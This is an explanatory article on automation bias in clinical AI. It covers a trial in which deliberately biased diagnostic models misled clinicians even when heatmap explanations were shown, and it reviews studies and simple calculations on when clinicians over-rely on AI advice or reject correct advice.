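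The trial's public registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. Another gave a high pneumonia score to everyone aged 80 or over. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the other two scores in the same case came from the standard model, so the tool did not look obviously broken.

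These biases are laboratory versions of the shortcuts that real models take, with the filter playing the part of a hospital scanner's characteristic look.

### What happened to accuracy

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives their accuracy with each kind of AI support and the change from that baseline.

| AI support | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
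|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased scores lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as standard scores raised it. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that most of the drop was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear. The added errors were mainly diagnoses of diseases that patients did not have, which is the error the team had built into the models. On a real ward, such an error could lead a clinician to give antibiotics to an 85-year-old who does not have pneumonia.

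A tool like this could raise a hospital's overall accuracy while worsening diagnoses for its oldest patients, and a hospital that tracked only the overall figure would miss the harm. Suppose clinicians always reacted as they did in the trial, and one case in ten resembled the biased ones. AI scores without explanations would then make clinicians about 1.5 points more accurate on average than they are alone. Clinicians would do worse on average with the AI than without it only if more than about a fifth of cases resembled the biased ones.

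The comparison with the baseline has some weaknesses. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones. That can't explain much of the drop, since accuracy rose on the standard-model cases in the same block of six. A more serious possibility is that very old or obese patients are harder to diagnose. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), the closest thing to a replication, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. It found that a model's own mistakes, with no bias built in, cut treatment accuracy from 62% to 50% on the same set of diagnoses.

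It is less clear how well an online survey predicts behaviour on a ward. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial by Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues, who expected the usual time pressure of clinical work to make such errors worse. That seems plausible, but doctors on a ward can also order another test or ring a radiologist, which the survey's participants could not do. The trial also used a biased model in half of the cases with AI. A tool in ordinary use should be wrong less often, so its users would have fewer chances to notice a pattern in its errors.

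### Why the explanations should have exposed the bias

The explanations were heatmaps laid over the chest X-ray, made with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). This method works backwards from a model's score to estimate how strongly each region of the image contributed to it. Regions that contributed more appear in a stronger colour.

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas that made no medical sense. The heart failure model's heatmap highlighted body fat, researcher Michael Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). In patients over 80, the pneumonia model's heatmap pointed to low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a score based on the patient's bones should raise suspicion. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that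 the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the scores.

This was a reasonable expectation, because explanations had exposed bad models before. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of recorded variables. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The same review notes that DeGrave and colleagues used maps of this kind to investigate the COVID-19 models that relied on text markers and image borders.

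But in those cases researchers had set out to examine a model and had time to do it. The clinicians in the trial were trying to diagnose a patient, and the heatmap was one more thing to look at. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) had already concluded from earlier research that making models more explainable does not solve the problem of wrong advice and may sometimes make people worse at detecting mistakes.

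### Why they did not restore accuracy

On the biased cases, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The team assigned the heatmaps at random, so this comparison is more trustworthy than the one with the baseline. The heatmaps could have reversed more than half of the loss in accuracy or slightly increased it, so the data are a little less definite than Jabbour's description of the effect on over-reliance as seemingly nil. The data do rule out a full recovery, because accuracy with heatmaps was still at least 4.9 points below the baseline.

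Accuracy on the standard model's cases was also about 1.5 points higher with heatmaps. If heatmaps helped by exposing bias, the advantage should have been much larger for the biased models than for the standard one. It was roughly the same, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, lists the reasons the researchers suggested. Clinicians may know too little about AI to spot a biased recommendation, and they may need more practice with explanations. Images may also be a poor way to show what a model is doing, and text might work better. The Hospitalist adds that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better than these participants, who decide on treatment. Radiologists would be an obvious group to test because they read X-rays every day.

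The heatmap's own limits probably matter too. It shows which part of the image influenced the model's score but not which feature the model used there. Colour over the spine could mean that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, or that the map is imprecise, as Grad-CAM maps often are. To draw the right conclusion, a clinician would have to know that a model can predict pneumonia from a patient's age. Even a clinician who then discarded the score would have to make the diagnosis unaided, and unaided participants were wrong 27% of the time.

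The trial was also a fairly easy test for heatmaps, because the highlighted regions were so implausible. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (2026) accepts that heatmaps sometimes help radiologists detect obvious failures, but warns that a convincing one can increase automation bias when the model is wrong.

The trial also did not test biased models that miss disease. All three biased models reported a disease too readily, and according to the registration, a heatmap appeared only when a score was above 50. Many real biases lead models to underestimate risk instead. Jenna Wiens, another of the researchers, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, so that a model learns to associate being female with low risk. It might give a woman with heart failure a score of 20, and under the trial's rules clinicians would have no heatmap to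 question.

### Later tests of explanations

Explanations seem to help somewhat when the AI's advice is mostly good. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists assessed skin lesions for melanoma, first with an AI's predictions alone and then with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. These figures are averages over all the lesions, so they don't show how the explanations affected the dermatologists when the AI was wrong.

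*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, and reports the effects of correct and incorrect predictions separately. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Participants named the syndrome before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Correct predictions often led people to fix a wrong answer, while incorrect ones either had no significant effect or led people into a mistake. After an incorrect prediction, confidence fell by 0.154 on average among participants who also saw which parts of the face the AI had relied on, and by 0.056 among those who saw only the prediction. The explanations might have given people some sense of when to doubt the AI. However, the standard errors are large, and a doctor who feels less sure has not necessarily changed the diagnosis.

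Neither of these studies tested the suggestion that text might succeed where pictures failed. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing so. The study recruited 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, China, ranging from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists (blood specialists). Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, answering three times per patient. They gave their first answer from the admission record alone. They gave their second after seeing the ten most likely diagnoses according to ChatGPT-o1, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. For the third, they could also read the model's analysis and reasoning.

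Physicians' scores rose significantly after they saw the list of diagnoses, mostly because the less experienced physicians caught up with the specialists. Reading the reasoning added no significant improvement. Yu and colleagues then examined cases where the model's list lacked the correct diagnosis. They call these responses "biased", but the term does not refer here to bias against a group of patients. The odds that a physician failed to improve were about 46 times as high when the list lacked the correct diagnosis, and about 54 times as high once the physician had also read the reasoning.

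Those large ratios are weak evidence that the model misled anyone. Their intervals run from about 6 to 5,900 and from about 7 to 6,900, so the true size of the effect is unknown. The outcome also groups unchanged answers with worse ones. A list without the right diagnosis gives doctors little to improve with, so one would expect no improvement even from a doctor who ignored the list completely. The experiment does support the conclusion that the reasoning did not help physicians overcome a bad list, but everyone read the reasoning after committing to a second answer and may have been reluctant to change it again.

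Physicians also rated the model's information much less favourably when its list was wrong. They gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show whether they had noticed the error on their own.

It is still unclear whether written explanations help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compares several explanation formats in radiology and observes that most research has assessed whether the models' diagnoses are correct but neglected how their explanations influence doctors.

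Studies of wrong AI advice can easily overstate its influence if they don't measure how often doctors make the same errors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an AI that suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations. Its suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and in 29 of those (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. The researchers also ran the AI in the background of 120 consultations where the doctor could not see it. It was wrong in 47 of these, and doctors made the same error in 19 of the 47 (40%).

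Doctors and AI evidently find some of the same cases misleading. The difference of about 16 points is a fairer estimate of the advice's effect, and it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Researchers who only count how often doctors agree with a wrong AI will count mistakes that doctors would have made anyway as effects of the AI. The trials with biased and wrong scores avoid this problem because they compare accuracy with and without AI.

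### Whether awareness of bias made a difference

The 2023 trial also asked participants about bias, and the result comes closer than most surveys to measuring what clinicians know. AuntMinnie reported that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI can have a systematic bias linked to patients' demographics, and that 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before.

The two news reports paraphrase the finding differently. Healthcare Dive's version is broader, with nearly 67% unaware that models could be systematically biased at all. The wording matters because a doctor who knew that models can fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner, but had never thought about age or race, might answer the two versions differently. Neither report gives the number of respondents. The trial's abstract lists 241 women as 57.7% of participants, which implies that about 418 people answered the question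 on gender. If the same number answered the question on bias, about 279 were unaware.

This result suggests much less awareness of bias than a 2023 survey in which 62% of American academic physicians ticked bias on a list of reservations, but the samples differed and ticking a listed worry takes less knowledge. Most of the trial's answers also probably predate the wide public discussion of AI that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so awareness may well have risen since.

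Clinicians in the trial had low awareness that AI models could be biased and did poorly at correcting the biased models, but the trial does not show that one caused the other. The researchers offered limited AI literacy as a possible reason for the poor correction. However, none of the outcomes in the University of Michigan registration compares aware with unaware clinicians, and the abstract reports no such comparison. The main registered outcome is diagnostic accuracy under each kind of AI support, and the others are accuracy in choosing treatments and accuracy for each diagnosis.

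The average result is consistent with awareness of AI bias making no difference or giving complete protection. If awareness made no difference, aware and unaware clinicians would each have lost about 11 points to the biased scores. If it gave complete protection, the aware third would have lost nothing and the others about 17 points, which produces the same average. Only separate results for the two groups could distinguish these possibilities, and even those would need careful interpretation, because clinicians who have heard of AI bias may differ in training or experience from those who haven't.

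It is also doubtful that this kind of general awareness would have helped much. A clinician who knew that AI can be biased by patient demographics still had no way of knowing that this model diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80. Each participant saw only three biased cases and received no feedback about which diagnoses were correct, so the rule would have been hard to infer. General awareness might have made clinicians more suspicious of every score, including the standard model's. That could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, which could erode the 2.9-point gain seen with standard scores.

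### Whether AI advice widens gaps between patients

An AI can affect inequality between patients either by giving worse advice for one group or because doctors respond differently to equally good advice depending on who the patient is. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*. They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to watch a video of a patient describing chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. An earlier study with the same videos had found race and gender bias in doctors' decisions.

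The physicians answered four questions on how urgently to treat the patient, the level of risk and which treatment to give. They then consulted OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and could revise their answers. For two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they could ask the model their own questions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), the published version of the study, adds that participants knew the researchers were studying AI's influence on decisions but not that the patient's identity was part of the experiment.

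Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 47% to 65% when the patient was a White man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. The gap between the groups was 16 points before and 15 points after, and the improvements did not differ significantly (P = 0.88). Accuracy was higher for the Black woman, the opposite of what one would expect from the earlier study. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them over a video call. If so, the trial may not show how they treat patients when unobserved.

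The researchers conclude that AI advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. That is a fair description of this one case, but with 25 physicians per video the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Before the trial, the team had also checked that GPT-4's suggestions stayed much the same whether or not the description mentioned the patient's race and gender. The result suggests that doctors accept good advice about as readily for one patient as for the other. It does not show how doctors respond when the advice changes with the patient's identity, as McCalla and colleagues found it did when psychiatric histories were vague.

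If the averages from the trial of biased models held for the pneumonia model, patients under 80 would get diagnoses 2.9 points more accurate than without AI, and many of those over 80 would get diagnoses 11.3 points less accurate. If doctors had been equally accurate with both groups without AI, using it would create a gap of about 14 points. This calculation is only illustrative, because the trial combined three different biases, one of which depended on the image rather than the patient. But it shows that a doctor with no prejudice could treat two groups unequally by giving the same weight to a score that is less reliable for one of them.

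## Why clinicians accept wrong advice

A doctor who gives an AI's output the same weight for every patient may be acting sensibly on the available information. If a hospital tells its doctors that a tool is 96% accurate but not which patients it gets wrong, following the tool will usually be the safer choice. Better information could prevent mistakes of this kind, but it may not help when doctors accept wrong advice for other reasons, such as seeing the AI's answer before forming their own or having only seconds to decide.

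### When deferring is the better bet

Suppose a clinician judging whether a patient has pneumonia is right 80% of the time, the vendor says the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. Because the answer is yes or no, exactly one of them is right when they disagree. Only the AI is right in 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192 of all cases, and only the clinician is right in 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032. They disagree in 0.224 of cases, and the AI is right in 0.192/0.224, or 86%, of those. A clinician with no other information should therefore accept the AI's answer when they disagree.

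Now suppose the AI's accuracy for this kind of patient is only 60%. It is right and the clinician wrong in 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. When they disagree, the AI is right in 0.12/0.44, or 27%, of cases, so the clinician should keep the original diagnosis. In general, the AI is more likely to be right in a disagreement when its accuracy on such patients is higher than the clinician's, which here is 80%. A clinician who always defers to the AI matches its accuracy, so these patients get the right diagnosis 60% of the time instead of 80%.

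This simple calculation treats the clinician as equally sure of every case. A doctor who can see an obvious pneumonia has good reason to overrule an AI that is usually right, because 80% is an average over easy and hard cases.

Clinicians would decide differently if they knew how well this particular tool performs in each subgroup, but knowing that AI can be biased doesn't give them that information. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for data-generating process), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, estimates that they give the AI more weight when they think it is more accurate. If clinicians do the same, an overall accuracy figure will lead them to trust the AI too much in the subgroup where it performs badly.

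Agreement between the clinician and the model is less reassuring if they share a bias. Both might underdiagnose heart failure in women, for instance. Suppose the clinician is 80% accurate and the AI is 60% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 8% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong 14% of the time (0.08/0.56). If instead the AI gets wrong every case that the clinician gets wrong, both are wrong in 20% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong 25% of the time (0.20/0.80). They also disagree in only 20% of cases instead of 44%, so the clinician has fewer prompts to look again.

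Clinicians can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and an X-ray finding makes the odds six times as high, which raises the chance to 40%. An AI then flags the same finding on the same X-ray. If the clinician treats this as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by six again, the estimate rises to 80%, even though the flag added no new information about the patient.

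Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when clinicians' double-counting of information they share with the AI makes AI assistance harmful. In their model, the benefit of assistance is the value of what the AI adds to the clinician's own information, minus the damage from combining the two badly. If the AI draws mostly on information the clinician lacks, even a clinician who double-counts does better with it. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the clinician worse, and only a sufficiently strong one helps. If the overlap is very large, the best arrangement is always for either the clinician or the AI to decide alone. This result is theoretical, but it means that an accurate tool can lower a clinician's accuracy even if the tool is unbiased.

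### How much error review leaves

The effect of review depends on how often the reviewer fixes wrong outputs and how often the same reviewer spoils right ones. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (d = 50%) and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs (f = 2%). If the AI is wrong for 4% of 1,000 patients, it makes 40 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but introduces about 19 new ones, leaving about 39 (3.9%). If the AI is wrong for 40% of the patients, the reviewer corrects 200 of 400 errors and introduces 12, leaving 212 (21.2%).

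Review therefore barely reduces the error rate in the first group and nearly halves it in the second. Even so, the second group's error rate is still more than five times the first group's, and slightly higher than it would be with a clinician who worked alone and was right 80% of the time.

Review lowers the error rate only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right outputs the reviewer overrides. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 24 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to override a right one. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 1.5 times as likely. These figures assume the reviewer is equally good at catching errors in both groups. A reviewer who shares the model's bias would catch fewer in the group with the 40% error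 rate. If d fell to 20% in that group and f were 2%, the error rate after review would be 33.2%.

### How much experience protects

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology provides estimates of both d and f. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

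| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The share of wrong suggestions that readers corrected (d, the last column) more than doubles with experience. When the suggestion was too high, inexperienced readers also moved further towards it than the others did. But the share of correct suggestions that readers departed from (f) is about a fifth at every level of experience, though some of this may be ordinary disagreement between neighbouring categories. At these rates, with 30% of suggestions wrong as in the 40-case set, inexperienced readers would have an error rate of about 38%, compared with 30% if they accepted every suggestion. Very experienced readers would have an error rate of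 about 29%, roughly the same as the supposed AI.

The 60-point fall among inexperienced readers overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice. Dratsch and colleagues did not report how the readers did without advice, so they might have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the advice had a far higher error rate than tools in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The 2023 trial of biased models did measure unaided accuracy, and found that the models' advice lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

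A smaller experiment on brain scans compared ratings made with and without AI and still found a large effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

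*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented, written breast imaging cases and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Each case came with an "AI" estimate of cancer risk, which either matched two radiologists' judgement or deliberately departed from it. Wrong estimates cut the accuracy of residents in their first three years from 77.3% to 45.3% overall, and from 92% to 48% on the cancer cases. The accuracy of residents in their fourth and fifth years barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

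Fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted wrong advice almost completely, which is surprising because Dratsch's very experienced radiologists followed so much of it. The task is a likely reason. The residents read a description of the findings instead of having to spot them in an image, and the wrong estimates were typically 41 percentage points from the right ones. All the senior residents had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so their resistance may come from specific training instead of years of practice.

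Experience seems to matter less in ordinary hospital use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US health system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The most experienced quarter of radiologists agreed with 80.6% of the AI's positive findings, and the rates in the other three quarters were as high as 87.2%. The differences could easily be due to chance. However, these rates count agreement with both correct and incorrect findings, so groups with similar rates could still differ in how well they told the two apart.

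When experience does protect clinicians from wrong advice, the reason is probably their medical skill rather than their knowledge of how models fail. In the surveys, senior clinicians rated their own understanding of AI no higher than juniors rated theirs. A skilled reader is surer of what the image shows and so more able to reject a wrong suggestion. This helps less when the case is hard or when the reader is prone to the same error as the model.

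Some of the extra deference among junior doctors is also justified. A doctor who is right 65% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time, but a doctor who is right 85% of the time should not. The results in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* fit this pattern. AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's shortlist contained the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%, after adjustment. The quarter of doctors with the lowest unaided accuracy gained about 35 percentage points, and the top quarter gained nothing. On the easiest cases, accuracy fell by 7.7 points. The researchers, one of whom works for the company that makes the tool, treat these subgroup results as exploratory. They ranked doctors and cases by unaided results from the same experiment, so doctors who were unlucky without AI would appear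 to improve with it.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even after looking at the evidence. It affects how people use advice from any source. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors treat AI advice differently from human advice. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Every X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

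Labelling the advice as coming from an AI or from a colleague made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. Both groups were far more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice. This weakens the case that AI literacy would solve the problem, because if doctors are equally misled by a colleague's wrong answer, at least part of the cause is unrelated to their beliefs about AI. The findings also show that doctors' stated scepticism about AI is a poor guide to whether they will reject its mistakes.

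Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored doctors on a diagnosis and led them to look for features that supported it. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for an opinion, but these participants saw the advice along with the X-ray. Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it because no group gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

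In the two cases where Gaube and colleagues gave doctors wrong advice, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians answered both incorrectly, while 28% and 17% answered both correctly. The researchers call the doctors who got both wrong "susceptible" and those who got both right "critical". But two cases are too few to show that some doctors are gullible by nature. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting wrong advice in each case, 25% would fail both times and 25% would succeed both times, which is close to the 28% observed for each. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including experience, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

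Anchoring is easier to measure when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were cancer cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests become unreliable when a sample contains too few cancer cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

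Averaging two estimates is often a good strategy, so these weights are not a mistake in themselves. On average, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, though by less. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert's estimate crossed 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, to the side the AI's estimate was on. This happened in 67 of 560 estimates, of which 29 changed from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong.

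Those 38 reversals are 7% of all 560 estimates, which the researchers report as the rate of automation bias. This rate understates how often experts gave in to a wrong AI, because the AI was right for many of the 560 estimates. But some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without any advice, since people sometimes give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI.

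### Low confidence, effort and time pressure

Doctors who are unsure of their own answer have more reason to rely on someone else's. The pathology experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI, as did, to a slight degree, those who had been more confident when working alone. Experts relied on it more when they felt confident in the answer they gave with its help. Relying on the AI may have raised their confidence, since people tend to feel surer of an answer once something else agrees with it.

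An AI's output can reassure a doctor without changing the diagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised a mammogram reading after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A doctor who becomes more confident for that reason has less reason to order another test, even though the evidence about the patient is the same.

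Doubting the AI doesn't always lead clinicians to override it. In the breast imaging experiment, junior residents gave wrong AI estimates a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for correct ones, so they seem to have had some doubt about the wrong estimates. They still chose the wrong next step more than half the time. Senior residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1. The juniors probably lacked a firm enough answer of their own to replace the AI's.

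Clinicians may also accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where a clinician can check it easily, for example by looking at a marked spot on a mammogram. Checking a diagnosis from a language model takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis, so accepting it saves much of the work. This is a hypothesis, and no study in the review tested it. Gaube's experiment offers some indirect support, because wrong advice was particularly harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

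When an AI marks nothing, it is easy for clinicians to stop looking. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The group was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is still worrying for oversight because the AI gave readers no wrong statement to question. Models that underestimate risk in one group of patients also fail without any visible sign of error.

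Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the pathology experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. With the timer, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times in each condition, but those wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the timer and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a long patient list. In the lung clot data, radiologists rejected 18.5% of the AI's positive findings on day shifts and 15.4% at night, but the difference was not significant, and day and night shifts differ in more than workload.

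Knowing that a tool fails on a certain kind of patient could still help with all of these causes, because a busy doctor can then focus on those patients. But it may not be enough, since a pathologist who knows that an AI's estimate is unreliable may still be influenced by having seen it.

### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also reject a good deal of correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) had five US cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without AI. Half showed severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and the AI flagged all 100 of these. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases alone and 83.8% with the AI, an improvement that could be due to chance. Even with the AI's correct warnings, they missed 16%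 of the severe cases.

Most of these misses were in patients whose valve was severely narrowed but whose pressure readings looked less alarming than usual. The cardiologists found 66.4% of such cases alone and 71.7% with the AI. Here the AI made no errors, so every mistake the cardiologists still made with it came from rejecting a correct output. None of the five cardiologists accepted its advice consistently, although all read faster with it, by about 24% overall.

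The cardiologists had some reason to be cautious, because the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis. About 15% of its warnings therefore went to patients whose stenosis the expert panel had not classed as severe. In ordinary practice, where severe disease is less common than in this test set, a larger share of warnings would be false. Playford and colleagues, who have ties to the software's developer, Echo IQ, attributed the result to lack of trust and entrenched habits. They had the impression that less experienced cardiologists accepted the advice more readily, but five readers are too few to establish that. If it is true, the habits that protect senior doctors from wrong advice may also lead them to reject correct advice.

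Radiologists in a larger experiment gave AI too little weight as well. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. A radiologist can make both mistakes at once by discounting AI in general but still counting its agreement as new evidence. The 2023 version of the paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case to either a human or the AI than to a human assisted by AI.

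Language models have produced a similar gap. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may never have received an answer as good as the ones GPT-4 gave alone, because they wrote their own questions, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt that produced the 92%. The trial did not measure how often physicians saw correct advice and rejected it.

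In routine use, radiologists in the lung clot study rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't say whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking it carefully. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also have contributed. The data show whether the radiologists and the AI agreed but not who was right, so neither rate measures how good the oversight was.

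General distrust of AI would lead clinicians to override more outputs, which could raise the error left after review. Suppose a warning about bias makes the reviewer more suspicious of every output, so that the share of wrong outputs they catch (d) rises from 50% to 70% and the share of correct outputs they override (f) rises from 2% to 10%. By the formula for error after review, the error falls from 21.2% to 18% for patients on whom the AI is wrong 40% of the time, but rises from 3.9% to 10.8% for those on whom it is wrong 4% of the time. If one patient in ten belongs to the group with the 40% error rate, the overall error after review roughly doubles, from about 5.6% to 11.5%. If the reviewer knew which patients were in that group and was more suspicious only with them, the overall error would be 5.3%.

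## Whether clinicians notice that a model is failing

If nobody has told clinicians which patients a tool gets wrong, they have to learn it by seeing the tool make mistakes and noticing what the affected patients have in common.

### Why bias is hard to see from one desk

Suppose an AI is wrong for 20% of patients in one group and 4% of everyone else, and a clinician sees ten patients from the affected group. Suppose also that every error comes to light. A single error looks like bad luck, so it probably takes at least two to suggest a pattern. The probability of two or more errors is one minus the probabilities of none and of exactly one:

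1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 0.62

The clinician has a 62% chance of seeing two or more errors in the affected group, compared with 6% in an unaffected group of the same size with an error rate of 4%. In the remaining 38% of cases for the affected group, the clinician sees at most one error and has little reason to suspect anything.

Two errors would be fairly strong evidence if the clinician already suspected this group, because two errors are about 11 times as likely at the higher error rate. But few clinicians suspect one particular group in advance, and the group a model fails on could be defined by age, sex, ethnicity, body size, scanner or implanted device. Suppose a clinician's patients fall into 20 separate groups of ten, and the AI is wrong 4% of the time in every group. There is then a 70% chance that at least one group will have two or more errors. A clinician who acted on every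 such cluster would often distrust the AI for patients on whom it is no less accurate than usual.

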